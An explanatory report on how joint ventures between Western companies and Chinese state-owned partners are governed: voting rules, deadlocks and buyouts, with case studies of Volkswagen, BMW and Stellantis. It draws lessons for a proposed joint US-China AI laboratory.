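# Joint ventures between Western firms and Chinese state-linked partners, and what they show about a shared frontier AI project

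## How joint ventures between foreign firms and Chinese state companies work

A joint venture is a company that two or more independent firms own and run together. Since 1979, Western companies have set up joint ventures in China with state-linked partners, meaning Chinese firms that a central or local government owns, part-owns or directs, in industries from cars and telecoms to aviation and chips. These ventures are the longest record of Western firms sharing control of a business with the Chinese state. Some people now want the United States and China to establish and run a leading AI laboratory together, as *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab* (Goldstein and Salib, 2025) proposes. The question is how much we can learn about such a project from the older ventures.

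### Why China wanted joint ventures

In 1979 China was short of capital, foreign exchange, advanced technology and skilled labour, which foreign manufacturers had, according to Decker's law-journal article on the joint venture law. Brown (1981), in *China's New Joint Venture Law*, connects the law with the modernisation policy that Premier Hua Guofeng had announced two weeks before the law was adopted. Brown expected officials to approve ventures according to how much they helped that policy. Power supply was an obvious candidate for a joint venture because, by one estimate that Brown cites, electricity shortages were cutting the country's productive capacity by as much as 20 percent.

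The 1979 law offered foreigners the equity joint venture, in which the owners divide profits in proportion to the capital they put in. This was the first vehicle that China officially opened to foreign investors (Gelatt, *China's New Cooperative Joint Venture Law*), so a foreign firm that wanted to own part of a Chinese factory generally needed a Chinese co-owner. Later laws also permitted wholly foreign-owned companies, but in selected industries the state still required a partner through ownership caps, which legally limit the share of a Chinese company that foreigners may hold. Foreign carmakers worked under one for decades before China lifted it. The caps are now part of a "negative list" of sectors that are closed to foreigners or open only on conditions. Under the State Council's *Regulation on the Implementation of the Foreign Investment Law* (2019), those conditions can cover the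 foreign share and the senior managers.

Foreign firms gained access to the Chinese market largely by providing technology. Economists call this technology-for-market bargain quid pro quo. The State Council's *Implementing Regulations for the Law on Chinese-Foreign Equity Joint Ventures* (1987), first issued in 1983, set the terms. A foreign partner could count machinery towards its share only if the venture could not do without it and China either could not make it or could not make it cheaply or reliably enough. Technology had to yield products that China urgently needed or could export, or bring a marked improvement in quality, productivity or the use of materials and energy. The Chinese partner could contribute the right to use its land, valued at the fee for a similar site.

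A venture could also license technology for a royalty. The licence could generally last no more than ten years, and the venture kept the right to use the technology after the licence expired.

### Who stands behind a state-owned partner

Under the *Company Law of the People's Republic of China* (2023), either the State Council, which is the central cabinet, or a local government acts as the owner of a state company. Either may delegate this role to a State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission (SASAC), which exists at both central and local level. A city-owned partner therefore answers to a different government, with different interests, than a centrally owned one. If the state owns the partner outright, the partner has no shareholders' meeting. Instead, the government agency acting as owner appoints the directors, except for the employees' representatives, and decides on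 mergers, capital and the distribution of profits.

Global Law Experts' *Corporate Governance of Sino-Foreign Joint Ventures*, a practitioner's guide by the lawyer Sharon Zhu, explains that a firm may count as state-owned even with half or less of its equity in state hands, provided that state capital holds the largest share and controls the firm in practice. According to Zhu, SASAC's rules on company charters formally bind the parent companies, but subsidiaries two or three tiers below often follow them too. A foreign firm dealing with what looks like a minor subsidiary can therefore face constraints set at the top of the group.

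Before such a partner votes on a large matter, it has to clear the matter internally. According to Zhu, major decisions, senior appointments, major projects and large movements of capital go first to the Party committee, the Chinese Communist Party's leading body inside a company. The state was more directly involved in the 1980s, when the government department in charge of the Chinese partner was normally also in charge of the joint venture. The department had a duty of "guidance", assistance and supervision, but it could not impose production plans.

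### From a unanimous board to a two-thirds vote

The National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Sino-Foreign Equity Joint Ventures* (1979) made each venture a limited liability company and required the government to approve its contract and charter. The law left much unspecified, and Brown called it enabling legislation that depended on a commercial code China did not yet have.

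The implementing regulations filled in the voting rules. The board of directors was the venture's highest authority, and there was no shareholders' meeting above it. Each owner appointed its own directors, in numbers that the owners negotiated "by reference to" their capital. The Chinese side named the chair and the foreign side the vice-chair. (A later text of the same law, translated as the *Law of the People’s Republic of China on Chinese-foreign Equity Joint Ventures*, let either side supply the chair.) Most business followed whatever procedure the charter laid down, but four matters needed the vote of every director present:

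- amending the charter
- ending the venture
- increasing or assigning its registered capital
- merging it with another organisation

These were reserved matters, decisions that a simple majority cannot take, so that a minority owner can block them.

That system formally ended on 1 January 2020, when the National People's Congress' *Law of the People's Republic of China on Foreign Investment* (2019) took effect. The new law repealed the joint venture law and put foreign-invested companies under the same Company Law as other companies. Existing ventures had five years to adapt. The Shanghai Municipal Government's *FAQ* (2024) on the transition describes the central step as a board resolution that makes the shareholders' meeting the highest authority in the board's place. All the directors had to sign it, so a minority owner could block the change that would remove its veto.

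The change went slowly. Many ventures had not adapted when the five-year period ran out at the end of 2024, according to Global Law Experts, though Zhu gives no count. Since January 2025, company registries have had instructions to refuse other filings from such ventures and to publicise the fact. An owner who refuses the change can therefore keep the old voting rules for a time, but the company's other filings will be blocked.

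For ventures that have made the change, the revised Company Law, in force since July 2024, requires more than half of the votes for ordinary shareholder resolutions. It requires at least two-thirds for changes to the charter or registered capital, and for any merger, division, dissolution or change of corporate form. Shareholders vote in proportion to their capital contributions unless the charter provides otherwise. The board, which ranks below the shareholders, decides business plans and appoints the manager. Each director has one vote, and a resolution needs the votes of more than half of all directors, counting absent directors in the total.

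### What a 50%, a 51% and a 75% owner can do

In a hypothetical venture with two owners, each owner's share of seats on the old board roughly matched its share of the capital, and the old charter let a majority of directors decide ordinary business. The new charter only repeats the statute.

| Share of the first owner | Decides alone, old rule | Other owner can block, old rule | Decides alone, new rule | Other owner can block, new rule |
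|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Nothing | Everything | Nothing | Everything |
| 51% | Ordinary business, if it has most of the seats | Reserved matters | Ordinary resolutions, including the election of directors | Reserved matters |
| 75% | Ordinary business | Reserved matters | Everything | Nothing |

The bottom row shows the reform's main effect. Under the old rule, a 25% owner had the same veto over a merger as a 50% owner, but only if one of its directors attended the meeting. The quorum was just over two-thirds, so on a board of eight, the majority owner's six directors could meet without the other two and pass the resolution unanimously. Under the new rule, a veto requires more than a third of the votes, so a 25% owner no longer has one.

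The 51% row looks almost unchanged, but it doesn't show a second change, in who controls the board. On an eight-seat board, 51% of the capital comes to about four seats, so a 51% owner might well have had no board majority. Now the shareholders' meeting elects the directors by simple majority, and a 51% owner could in principle fill all the elected seats with its own people. The 49% owner therefore needs a charter clause that guarantees it seats. That clause is fairly safe, because a 49% owner can block any amendment to the charter. A 25% owner with the same clause can lose it in a single vote, unless the charter also raises the threshold for amending itself.

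Minority owners can bargain for more than the statute gives them, such as a threshold above two-thirds or extra reserved matters like the annual budget. Zhu adds that success depends on bargaining power and may be hard to achieve in practice. These protections can go in either of two documents. The Chinese law firm Han Kun (2025) distinguishes the joint venture agreement, which records the commercial bargain between the owners, from the articles of association, which are the company's charter. A state partner may have to use an official template for the charter, and in that case Zhu advises putting the vetoes in the agreement. This is probably the best available option, but the protection is limited because the agreement is a contract between the owners, and if one of them ignores it, the other has to enforce it.

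### What happens in a deadlock

If the owners of a 50-50 venture disagree about building a second factory, neither has the votes to decide, and the venture is deadlocked. This favours whichever owner is content with things as they are, because without a new resolution the last approved business plan stays in force and the current managers keep carrying it out. Directors whose terms have run out also keep serving until successors take office. The old regulations had a similar effect, since they required the owners to keep performing every part of their contract that was not in dispute.

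When the directors cannot agree, the contract can have them refer the question to the chief executives of the two parent companies and, if that fails, to a mediator or arbitrator. The old regulations had a basic version of this process, which began with "friendly discussions" and then went to arbitration if the owners had agreed to it in writing, or to the Chinese courts if they had not. Arbitration could take place outside China if both sides consented. Arbitration works best for disputes over what the contract means. An arbitrator is badly placed to decide whether a second factory is a good investment, because that is not really a legal question.

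One owner can also buy out the other. A contract may fix the procedure and price in advance; otherwise, both sides have to agree. Under the old regulations, an owner needed its partner's consent and official approval to sell to a third party. The current law makes this easier. The seller notifies its partner, which has thirty days to match the offer. An owner can compel the company itself to buy its shares only in particular cases, such as five profitable years in a row without a dividend or serious abuse by a controlling shareholder, and a disagreement over strategy does not qualify. A state-owned partner typically also has to take any transfer of shares through its own internal approvals.

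As a last resort, any owner with at least 10% of the votes, including the 25% owner in the example, can ask a court to dissolve the company. But the company must be in serious difficulty, its survival must threaten the shareholders with heavy losses, and there must be no other solution.

Joint ventures traditionally had a fixed term, which also limits how long a deadlock can last. The old regulations set the term at 10 to 30 years for ordinary projects and up to 50 for large or technologically advanced ones, and both owners had to agree to an extension. Under the current law, continuing past the term in the charter takes a two-thirds vote. A stalemate keeps the venture going until the term expires but then closes it, so an owner who wants to leave has the most bargaining power as that date approaches. Under the old regulations, the Chinese partner kept the account books and documents after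 a venture closed.

### Formal control, working control and outside vetoes

Shares and board seats give formal control, but working control, the power to run the company from day to day, can lie with someone else. In the old ventures, the chair was the legal representative, who acts for the company in law, while a general manager, Chinese or foreign, organised the daily work and appointed and dismissed subordinates. An owner with half the board seats and its own choice of general manager could decide most of what happened in the factory without winning a board vote. An owner that alone understood the technology had a similar advantage, at least until its partner's engineers learned it.

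The current law leaves the manager's powers to the charter and the board, so the right to nominate the manager can be worth more than several percentage points of equity. An owner also benefits from having its own finance director in the company, because it then rarely needs to ask to see the accounting books. Shareholders may ask to see them, but the company can refuse if it has good reason to suspect an improper purpose, and the shareholder must then sue.

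Governments can overrule both kinds of control. US export controls require a licence to send certain goods, software and technical knowledge abroad or to particular recipients. The Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of organisations that may not receive controlled US goods and technology without a licence. Once a joint venture is on that list, its American owner needs a licence to send it a controlled machine or design, however many votes the owner holds. China can intervene through its security review of foreign investment, whose decisions are final under the Foreign Investment Law.

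## Volkswagen with SAIC and FAW, 1984 to 2026

Volkswagen has two main joint ventures in China, both with state-owned partners. SAIC Motor answers to the city of Shanghai, and FAW Group, based in Changchun, answers to the central government. Volkswagen owns 50% of the venture with SAIC and 40% of the one with FAW, so the two can be used to compare equal and minority ownership by the same foreign company over more than thirty years.

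### The contracts and the shares

Volkswagen began talks about a Chinese car plant in 1978. According to Volkswagen Group's company history, the two sides dropped an initial large-scale plan because it did not suit Chinese industry and Volkswagen could not afford it. In 1982 they instead signed a contract to assemble cars in Shanghai, and the first Chinese-built Santana came off the line in April 1983. The joint venture contract followed in October 1984. Chancellor Helmut Kohl and Premier Zhao Ziyang watched the signing in Beijing, according to the motoring website The Truth About Cars (2011). Each side took half of the joint venture, which had a 25-year term.

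The partners have always renewed their contract years before it was due to expire. They first renewed it in April 2002, eight years early (Zhang, 2024, *SAIC, Volkswagen Extend China JV Tie-Up to 2040*), which extended it to 2030. In November 2024 they extended it again to 2040, for a total of 55 years (Shanghai Municipal Commission of Commerce, 2024, *Shanghai-based SAIC Volkswagen extends partnership to 2040*). Volkswagen says it renews early because new models take years to plan and pay for. Early renewal also stops either owner from using an approaching expiry date as leverage.

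The FAW venture dates from February 1991, according to Volkswagen Group China's *Partner*. FAW holds 60%, Volkswagen and its Chinese holding company 30%, and Audi, Volkswagen's premium brand, 10%. FAW got its majority partly by accident. Caixin Global's *Stalled Distribution Deal, Sales Slump Add to Audi’s China Woes* (2017) traces it to a 1995 plan to give 10% to a Taiwanese company. The plan failed, and because the partners were in a hurry, the shares went to FAW.

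The split became so contentious that the Chinese and German governments took it up. FAW eventually agreed to sell 9% to Audi, which would have raised the German side's share to 49%, and by July 2015 Chinese regulators were reviewing the sale. Volkswagen's emissions-cheating scandal then left Audi without the cash to complete the purchase. Volkswagen Group still listed its share as 40% in its accounts for 2021. In the Shanghai venture, according to the same accounts, Volkswagen held half of the manufacturing company but only 30% of the separate sales company.

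Both ventures started with old equipment. The Shanghai machinery came from Brazil and the Changchun machinery from a plant that Volkswagen had closed in the United States, according to *VWの中国合弁事業におけるコーポレート・ガバナンスと競争力* (Kazama, 2017), a Japanese study of how Volkswagen governs the two companies. Until the late 1990s most buyers were taxi companies and government offices, and Volkswagen limited its risk by selling them models about a generation behind those it sold in rich countries.

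### Who held which post

Kazama lists the directors and top managers of both ventures in 2012.

| | SAIC Volkswagen | FAW-Volkswagen |
|---|---|---|
| Board seats | 6 Chinese, 6 German | 8 Chinese, 6 German |
| Chair | SAIC's chairman | FAW's chairman |
| Vice-chair | Volkswagen's head of China | Volkswagen's head of China |
| President (general manager) | Chinese | Chinese |
| Finance | German, as head of commercial affairs | German |
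| Engineering | German | German |
| Sales | Chinese | Chinese |

Kazama does not name a head of purchasing at either venture, but Volkswagen's group director of purchasing sat on both boards. The division of posts seems to have lasted in Shanghai. A later Audi announcement lists a SAIC vice-president as president of the venture and Holger Santel as in charge of commercial affairs.

FAW held eight of the fourteen board seats, so it could outvote Volkswagen on ordinary business but not on reserved matters. Volkswagen could still influence decisions by coordinating its two joint ventures. Five of its six directors also sat on the board of the SAIC venture, while SAIC and FAW, which compete with each other, each had directors on only one board. In 2004 Volkswagen set up a central office for its Chinese business, which planned models and investment for both ventures. By 2012 the head of that office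 sat on the parent company's management board.

Volkswagen also made important components in separate companies that it controlled. It owned 60% of the firms making engines, gearboxes and platforms (the shared underbody of a range of models), and all of the firm making automatic gearboxes. FAW could therefore hold a majority of the car company but only a minority of its component suppliers. Kazama regards these component firms as a way to protect core technology and to influence which models the ventures launched and where they built factories.

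### Thun's three kinds of partner

In 2004 the Shanghai venture looked like a failing model. Its market share had dropped from 54% in 1996 to 26.8% in 2002 and 15.5% in the first eight months of 2004. These figures come from a talk by the political scientist Eric Thun, who thought the Chinese partner was a major cause of the decline. In *German and Japanese Auto JVs in China*, Thun (2004) argued that foreign carmakers differed widely in how far they could "neutralize" or isolate their partner's influence, and that this became a key factor in their success.

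In Thun's terms, SAIC was a "developmental" partner to Volkswagen. Shanghai wanted a local parts industry as well as cars, and Thun's chart of the city government in 1997 shows SAIC sharing a director with the office in charge of replacing imported parts. Pressure also came from Beijing. In a 1987 speech at a conference on making the Santana with Chinese parts, Zhu Rongji, then a vice-chair of the State Economic Commission and later China's premier, said China had spent more than $10 billion on imported technology and equipment since 1983 (Zhu 2017). Shanghai Volkswagen had 2 active suppliers in 1986 and 248 in 1997, when about 85% of its purchases by value came from Shanghai.

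Thun classed SAIC as an "equal" partner in Shanghai GM, its venture with General Motors. The categories therefore describe relationships, since the same company can be developmental with one foreign firm and equal with another. At Guangzhou Honda the Chinese side was a "silent" partner, which Thun's talk presents as an advantage for Honda. A developmental partner has a disadvantage for the foreign firm, because a city that wants to build up its own suppliers will not readily let the venture buy better or cheaper parts elsewhere.

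Thun's figures only partly support the argument. Guangzhou Honda had a silent partner but also bought locally, with 72% of its parts by value coming from Guangdong province. Shanghai Volkswagen had few serious rivals in 1996, but by 2004 it was competing with General Motors, Honda and others, and it would have lost market share with any partner.

Volkswagen's recovery is harder to reconcile with the claim. By Kazama's figures, its two ventures together sold about 490,000 cars in 2005, roughly 12% of the passenger market, and just over 3 million in 2013, roughly 17%. That year Volkswagen overtook General Motors to lead the market again, and five of the ten best-selling models were Volkswagens. It still had the same partners and the same ownership shares in the ventures. FAW-Volkswagen also prospered, although FAW held a majority. In 2021 it earned €3.8 billion after tax, about three times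 as much as the Shanghai manufacturing and sales companies combined, though it had the advantage of making Audis.

The evidence seems to fit the claim that Volkswagen did well when it controlled the models and core components and its partners still had enough influence and profit to be helpful. A broader explanation is that Volkswagen may simply have got better at neutralising its partners after 2004. The central office and the overlapping directors fit this explanation, as does a 2011 China Daily report, quoted by The Truth About Cars, that foreign carmakers were "sidelining their Chinese counterparts from business partners to factory providers". But Kazama also credits Volkswagen's success to good relations with the partners and the state, which brought early notice of policy changes and quick approval for factories. Volkswagen would have put those advantages at risk by shutting its partners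 out.

Thun's explanation also does little to account for the next decline. Annual sales at SAIC Volkswagen fell from a peak of 2.07 million in 2018 to 1.22 million in 2023, according to Zhang. By then Volkswagen's main problem was that Chinese buyers increasingly preferred Chinese cars.

### The engine and gearbox allegation

In July 2012 the German business newspaper Handelsblatt reported that FAW was copying Volkswagen technology for its own cars. According to The Local's *Chinese 'theft' leaves VW competing against self* (2012), the allegation concerned four patents and included the EA111 petrol engine. Volkswagen also suspected FAW of planning an unlicensed copy of its MQ200 gearbox. It expected FAW to use the gearbox in a car for export to Russia, where Volkswagen was also trying to grow.

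In 2010, Volkswagen discovered FAW's plans to build the engine, according to Carscoops, another motoring site that followed the newspaper's account. Volkswagen's chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, confronted FAW's chairman, Xu Jianyi, who promised to investigate. Some months later FAW blamed an engineer who had "misunderstood something". By then, according to the newspaper's engineering sources, FAW had built a factory in Changchun and was making the engine, although its agreement with Volkswagen allowed such parts only in the joint venture's own products.

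FAW said publicly that it had received no official letter from Volkswagen. According to Gasgoo's *FAW has not received notification from VW regarding intellectual property theft*, a FAW representative added that a partner with a complaint would first discuss it with FAW. The denial does not strictly contradict the story about Winterkorn, since a conversation between two executives is not an official letter.

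The matter never reached a court or an arbitrator. At a board meeting in November 2012, Winterkorn and Xu concluded that neither side had infringed the other's rights and agreed to extend the venture by 25 years, according to Shanghai Daily's *VW-FAW tie-up to last another 25 years*. A spokesman confirmed the finding in AFP's *VW says air cleared over industrial espionage in China* (2012) but said the partners had not yet renewed the contract. According to Kazama, they signed the renewal in October 2014, for a term to 2041.

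The public evidence doesn't settle whether FAW copied anything. The allegation came from unnamed people in one newspaper. FAW's chairman denied it, and so did Volkswagen, which needed his agreement to extend a contract due to expire in 2016. China accounted for about a third of Volkswagen's worldwide sales at the time, so Volkswagen had a strong reason to drop the claim even if it was true. A patent is worth less when enforcing it would put that much of the owner's business at risk. Volkswagen at least had the plans and then a factory as physical evidence to follow. A partner who copied an AI model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the model, would leave far fewer physical traces.

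### Audi's second partner

FAW had been the only Chinese partner making Audis. In November 2016 Volkswagen and SAIC signed an agreement to make and sell them at the Shanghai venture too, which infuriated FAW, according to Caixin Global's *Audi's Joint-Venture Partner in China Fumes Over New Pact With Rival* (2016). FAW relied heavily on the Audi business because its own brands were struggling (Spring and Shirouzu, *Volkswagen's Audi in talks for second China tie-up, dealers uneasy*, 2016). Audi had long resented its share of the profits from FAW-Volkswagen and wanted to depend less on FAW.

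FAW's majority in its own venture gave it no vote on a contract between Volkswagen and SAIC. The effective resistance came from Audi's roughly 460 existing dealers, who said they had been losing money for three years and feared a second sales network. On 21 November, their investors threatened to stop selling Audis within a week. After eight hours of talks on 30 November, Audi promised to go ahead with SAIC only if the existing dealers could make long-term profits. China Daily (2016) reports that Audi suspended the talks on distribution but not those on production. SAIC's chairman told shareholders that the compromise was "no big deal".

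The dealers then refused to commit to sales targets for 2017. Audi's Chinese sales fell by 35% in January and 22% over the first quarter, and Audi lost its lead in the luxury market to Mercedes-Benz and BMW. In February the dealers demanded that Audi, which had sold 591,600 cars in China in 2016, delay a second venture until it sold a million a year there.

Meanwhile, FAW was considering a 50-50 sales company with Audi to make the SAIC plan less attractive. People close to the matter told Caixin that FAW was also asking the government not to approve the SAIC plan. FAW had a good argument, because the State Council had said in October 2016 that officials should not, in principle, approve new ventures for fuel-powered cars.

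In May 2017 Audi offered the dealers 6 billion yuan (about $869 million) in compensation for weak sales in 2016, on condition that they accept the new targets, according to Feng's *Audi Agrees to Compensate Dealers Amid Partnership Row* (2017). Later that month the two sides settled the main dispute in talks that included FAW but not SAIC. Audi gave up the separate network and promised that no SAIC-built Audi would go on sale before 2022, according to Caixin Global's *Audi Removes Biggest Obstacle in Dealer Conflict* (2017). SAIC could still open dealerships inside the existing network.

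FAW and the dealers delayed the project by years but did not stop it, and Audi is now one of the Shanghai venture's brands. The dealers had no board seat, but they delayed the project more than FAW could with its 60% stake, because Audi could not sell cars without them.

### The Urumqi plant

Equal ownership became a problem for Volkswagen in Xinjiang, where China has detained large numbers of Uyghurs and other Muslims. SAIC Volkswagen opened a small plant in Urumqi, the region's capital, in 2013. According to Kazama, the plant could assemble 50,000 cars a year from kits, with room to expand to 300,000. It employed 362 of the venture's roughly 30,500 workers.

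Volkswagen's directors held half the board seats, so they could have refused to approve new models or new money for the plant, but they needed SAIC's votes to sell it. SAIC was owned by a Chinese city and was probably reluctant to help its partner with a sale that would have looked like a protest against government policy, so any deadlock would have favoured SAIC.

Volkswagen Group announced the exit in November 2024, together with the extension to 2040. It said the joint venture had sold the site "due to economic reasons", along with test tracks in Turpan, also in Xinjiang, and in Anting, near Shanghai. The economic case was strong by then, as sales had fallen by two-fifths since 2018 and the partners were cutting their capacity for petrol cars. Volkswagen may have obtained the sale as part of the renewal deal, or SAIC may no longer have needed the plant. In either case, Volkswagen left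 only once there was a commercial reason that both owners could accept in public.

### Chinese technology in Volkswagen's cars

Volkswagen's chief executive, Oliver Blume, told China Daily (2025) that two years earlier the company had lacked the right products and approach for China. Volkswagen had spent decades bringing engines and platforms to its partners, but electric-car buyers cared more about software, batteries and driver assistance, which Chinese firms developed faster and more cheaply. Gasgoo's *Auto Joint Ventures in China Seek a New Way Forward* (2026) concludes that foreign carmakers have lost the technological lead that had let them trade technology for market access.

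Volkswagen went outside its two old partnerships for much of what it lacked. In April 2024 it signed an agreement with XPeng, a privately founded Chinese electric carmaker, to develop an electronic architecture, the system of computers and wiring that controls a car. *大众汽车在中国重建技术体系* (2026), an article from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网, reports that the work started from XPeng's own latest architecture. XPeng worked with Volkswagen's Chinese technology company and the Chinese arm of Cariad, Volkswagen's software unit. The article cites an analysis by the market research firm Counterpoint, which credits Volkswagen with the safety and validation methods and its Chinese engineers with the local development.

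The result is the China Electronic Architecture, which Volkswagen Group's announcement calls the group's "first self-developed zonal electronic architecture", although XPeng helped develop it. The partners finished it in 18 months and cut the number of control units in the car by about 30%, according to 凤凰网's *大众发布VEGA技术矩阵* (2026). Carizon, Volkswagen's joint venture with the Chinese chip and driving-software company Horizon Robotics, supplies driver assistance and is developing a chip.

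On 28 October 2026 Volkswagen presented the combined technology as VEGA, which consists of a platform for compact cars, the new architecture and a driver-assistance system. Much of the work happened in Hefei, where Volkswagen has its largest development centre outside Germany, with more than 3,000 development staff. A third car venture, Volkswagen Anhui, is in the same province, and Volkswagen owns 75% of it. Volkswagen says an AI tool built on the architecture has cut software function tests from three days to two or three hours. Counterpoint cautions that this figure does not measure how much faster the whole development process has become.

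These arrangements have changed what the state partners receive. The ID. AURA T6, which FAW-Volkswagen launched in September 2026, uses the China Electronic Architecture and Carizon's driver assistance, according to VW News Blog's *Auto China 2026* (2026). FAW is therefore getting Chinese technology through its German partner. SAIC has itself supplied some, working closely with Audi on an electric car for China, and InsideEVs describes the German side as having gone from teacher to student.

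It is less clear how much of the technology Volkswagen will use in Europe. The company plans to export Chinese-built models to seven markets in 2026 and to adapt the platform and architecture for use abroad. It is also considering the XPeng-developed architecture for its mainstream European models, according to TechNode's *Volkswagen considers taking Xpeng-developed vehicle architecture to Europe* (2026). But two days before the VEGA launch, it agreed with the Dutch chipmaker NXP to build a separate global architecture, with the first car due in 2027. Running two systems means paying twice for testing, supply and software maintenance, and Volkswagen has not decided whether one will replace the other.

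Germany still supplies FAW-Volkswagen with finished premium cars, although the electronics in the venture's newest electric model come largely from Chinese engineers. Gasgoo's *FAW-Volkswagen and Volkswagen Group sign cooperation MOU* (2026) reports that at Shanghai's import fair in November 2026, the two companies signed a memorandum under which the venture will import Audi cars and some components from the German group starting in 2027. FAW-Volkswagen is also exporting cars it builds in China.

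## What foreign carmakers did when the ownership caps were lifted

For most of Volkswagen's time in China, no foreign carmaker could own more than 50% of a company making cars there, so we can't infer from its equal share of the Shanghai venture whether it would have preferred a larger one. In 2018 China announced that it would lift the cap, and foreign carmakers could begin to show their preferences through the stakes they chose.

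The National Development and Reform Commission, China's main economic planning agency, published the timetable on 17 April 2018. The cap would end that year for makers of new energy vehicles (the Chinese term for electric and plug-in hybrid cars), in 2020 for commercial vehicles, and in 2022 for all passenger cars. According to BusinessLive's *China will lift ownership limits on some foreign car makers* (2018), a rule limiting each foreign carmaker to two joint venture partners would also end in 2022. The law firm Clifford Chance's *China Eases Restrictions on Foreign Investment* (2018) explains that a new negative list, in force from 28 July 2018, wrote the dates for commercial vehicles and passenger cars into law.

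Caixin's *China Rolls Out Timetable for Ending Caps on Car-Making Ventures* (2018) reported that lifting the caps would probably help electric-car producers like Tesla most and have little effect on existing ventures, which proved mostly right.

| Foreign company | Business in China | What it did |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | New plant in Shanghai | Owned 100% from the start; production began in December 2019 |
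| Volkswagen | Electric-car venture in Anhui | Raised its share to 75% in December 2020 |
| BMW | BMW Brilliance | Agreed in October 2018 to go from 50% to 75%; completed in February 2022 |
| Stellantis | Jeep venture with GAC | Announced a move from 50% to 75% in January 2022; gave up in July |
| Volkswagen | SAIC Volkswagen | Kept 50%; renewed in November 2024 to 2040 |
| Toyota | New Lexus plant in Shanghai | Owns 100%; announced in February 2025 |
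| Honda | GAC Honda | Kept 50%; renewed in July 2026 to 2038 |
| General Motors | SAIC-GM | Kept 50%; renewed in August 2026 to 2047 |
| Mercedes-Benz | Beijing Benz | Still shares control with BAIC |

### New plants and a new venture

Tesla, which had no joint venture to end, was the first foreign carmaker to build a wholly owned plant in China, and Toyota was the second. In February 2025, Toyota's finance chief, Yoichi Miyazaki, announced that a wholly owned company would develop and make electric cars and batteries in Shanghai for Lexus, Toyota's luxury brand (Fortune, 2025). Construction began that June. The plant is expected to make 100,000 cars a year, starting in 2027, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *Toyota breaks ground on EV, battery plant in Jinshan* (2025). China Daily's *Shanghai substation powers up Lexus' EV production plans* (2026) puts the investment at 14.6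 billion yuan ($2.14 billion).

Toyota kept its older partnership with FAW and went alone only for the new business, which Argus Media's *Japan's Toyota starts building EV plant in Shanghai* (2025) calls an unusual move for a foreign carmaker. Toyota signed its agreement for the project directly with the city of Shanghai and the local district. The city owns SAIC, the partner of both Volkswagen and General Motors, but its stake in those two large joint ventures did not stop it from hosting wholly foreign-owned competitors.

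Volkswagen also treated its older and newer ventures differently. Volkswagen Anhui began in 2017 as an electric-car venture with Anhui Jianghuai (JAC), a state-owned carmaker. Volkswagen raised its share to 75% in December 2020, according to Volkswagen Group China, which gives no price. The venture was three years old, so Volkswagen had far less to buy than it would have had at its older ventures in Shanghai or Changchun.

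Volkswagen misjudged the market even though it controlled its Anhui venture. The venture's first model, an electric SUV called the ID. UNYX 06, went on sale at more than 200,000 yuan, and the company then had to cut the price repeatedly. Liu Zhanshu, who runs the Anhui sales company, called this a strategic pricing error in a speech reported in Gasgoo's *VW Anhui's Liu Zhanshu* (2026). Liu said each cut led customers to expect another.

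### What BMW got for €3.7 billion

BMW was the first foreign carmaker to use the new rules to take over an existing venture, according to *BMW plans to take control of China joint venture* (Mcmorrow, 2018). It signed the agreement on 11 October 2018 with Brilliance China Automotive, a Hong Kong-listed company whose largest shareholder belonged to the province of Liaoning. The deal needed the consent of Brilliance's shareholders, and about 63% of those represented at a meeting in January 2019 voted for it, according to *Milestone in the expansion of BMW Brilliance Automotive* (Borgmann). BMW still had to wait three years for the cap on passenger cars to end. The shares changed hands on 11 February 2022, the day the Chinese authorities issued the venture a new business licence.

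BMW paid €3.735 billion in cash for another 25% of its joint venture. In the BMW Group financial statements for 2022, it valued the 50% it already owned at €12.341 billion. At that rate, the additional 25% would have been worth about €6.2 billion, so BMW paid roughly 60% of the value.

Timing is part of the explanation, because the partners agreed on a price of €3.6 billion in 2018 and the business grew while they waited. They had planned capacity for 650,000 cars a year by the early 2020s, but the venture built more than 700,000 in 2021.

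BMW was also in a strong bargaining position. Brilliance's own brands were losing money, and its half of the BMW venture had earned more than the whole company's net profit. The joint venture contract was due to expire in 2028, six years after the law would stop requiring BMW to have a partner. Under the deal, Brilliance gave up half of its stake, but the contract was extended to 2040. Brilliance may have preferred a quarter of the profits for twelve more years to the risk of having nothing after 2028.

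BMW's most obvious gain is a larger share of the profits, 75% instead of 50%. The stake also gives BMW more control than the parties could have counted on when they set the price. They signed before the old joint venture law was replaced by the two-thirds rule, which normally leaves a 25% owner without a veto.

A large majority stake does not always bring sole control, however. In November 2026 Mercedes-Benz filed plans for a company that will buy parts for Beijing Benz, its venture with BAIC, a carmaker owned by the city of Beijing. According to *Mercedes-Benz plans new China parts sourcing JV amid localization push* (Ma, 2026), Mercedes-Benz's Chinese holding company will own 70% of the new company and Beijing Benz 30%, but the two will control it jointly. They can presumably share control by giving Beijing Benz contractual vetoes.

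BMW's 75% stake gave it control of its venture with Brilliance, so it now treats the venture as a subsidiary. Before 2022, BMW reported only its share of the venture's profit. Since then, it has reported all of the venture's revenue, costs and cash, and deducted Brilliance's quarter separately. The venture held €8.7 billion in cash when BMW took control, so BMW's car division recorded a net cash inflow of €5 billion after paying the €3.7 billion purchase price. BMW could not spend that money freely, because Brilliance still owned a quarter of the venture, but it now had the deciding vote on how to use it.

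BMW's accounts also include a value for the venture's contractual rights to use certain BMW production technologies and trademarks. When BMW took control, it valued those rights at €7.8 billion, compared with €6.4 billion for the venture's property, plant and equipment. It gave the rights a useful life of six to seven years, about the time left on the old contract. Until 2022, BMW owned only half of the company that held these rights. With a majority stake, it controlled both the technology and the company using it.

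### Stellantis and GAC

Stellantis, which owns Jeep, Peugeot and Fiat, tried to do the same as BMW. It owned half of a venture making Jeeps with Guangzhou Automobile Group (GAC), which the city of Guangzhou owns. On 27 January 2022, weeks after the cap ended, Stellantis announced plans to raise its share to 75%. GAC replied that it had not agreed and had learned of the announcement from Stellantis's website (Kable, 2022, *GAC Rebuffs Stellantis' Chinese Joint Venture Plans*).

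On 18 July, Stellantis (2022) said it would end the venture because of a "lack of progress" towards a majority stake. It wrote off about €297 million and said it would import Jeeps instead. Its chief executive, Carlos Tavares, then said that GAC had chosen to breach a binding memorandum of understanding, and that political influence on business with its Chinese partners was growing "by the day". GAC said it was "deeply shocked" and that Stellantis had failed to keep its own commitments (Euronews, *GAC hits back at Stellantis over collapse of Chinese JV*, 2022). In January, GAC had said that the two sides had signed no formal agreement.

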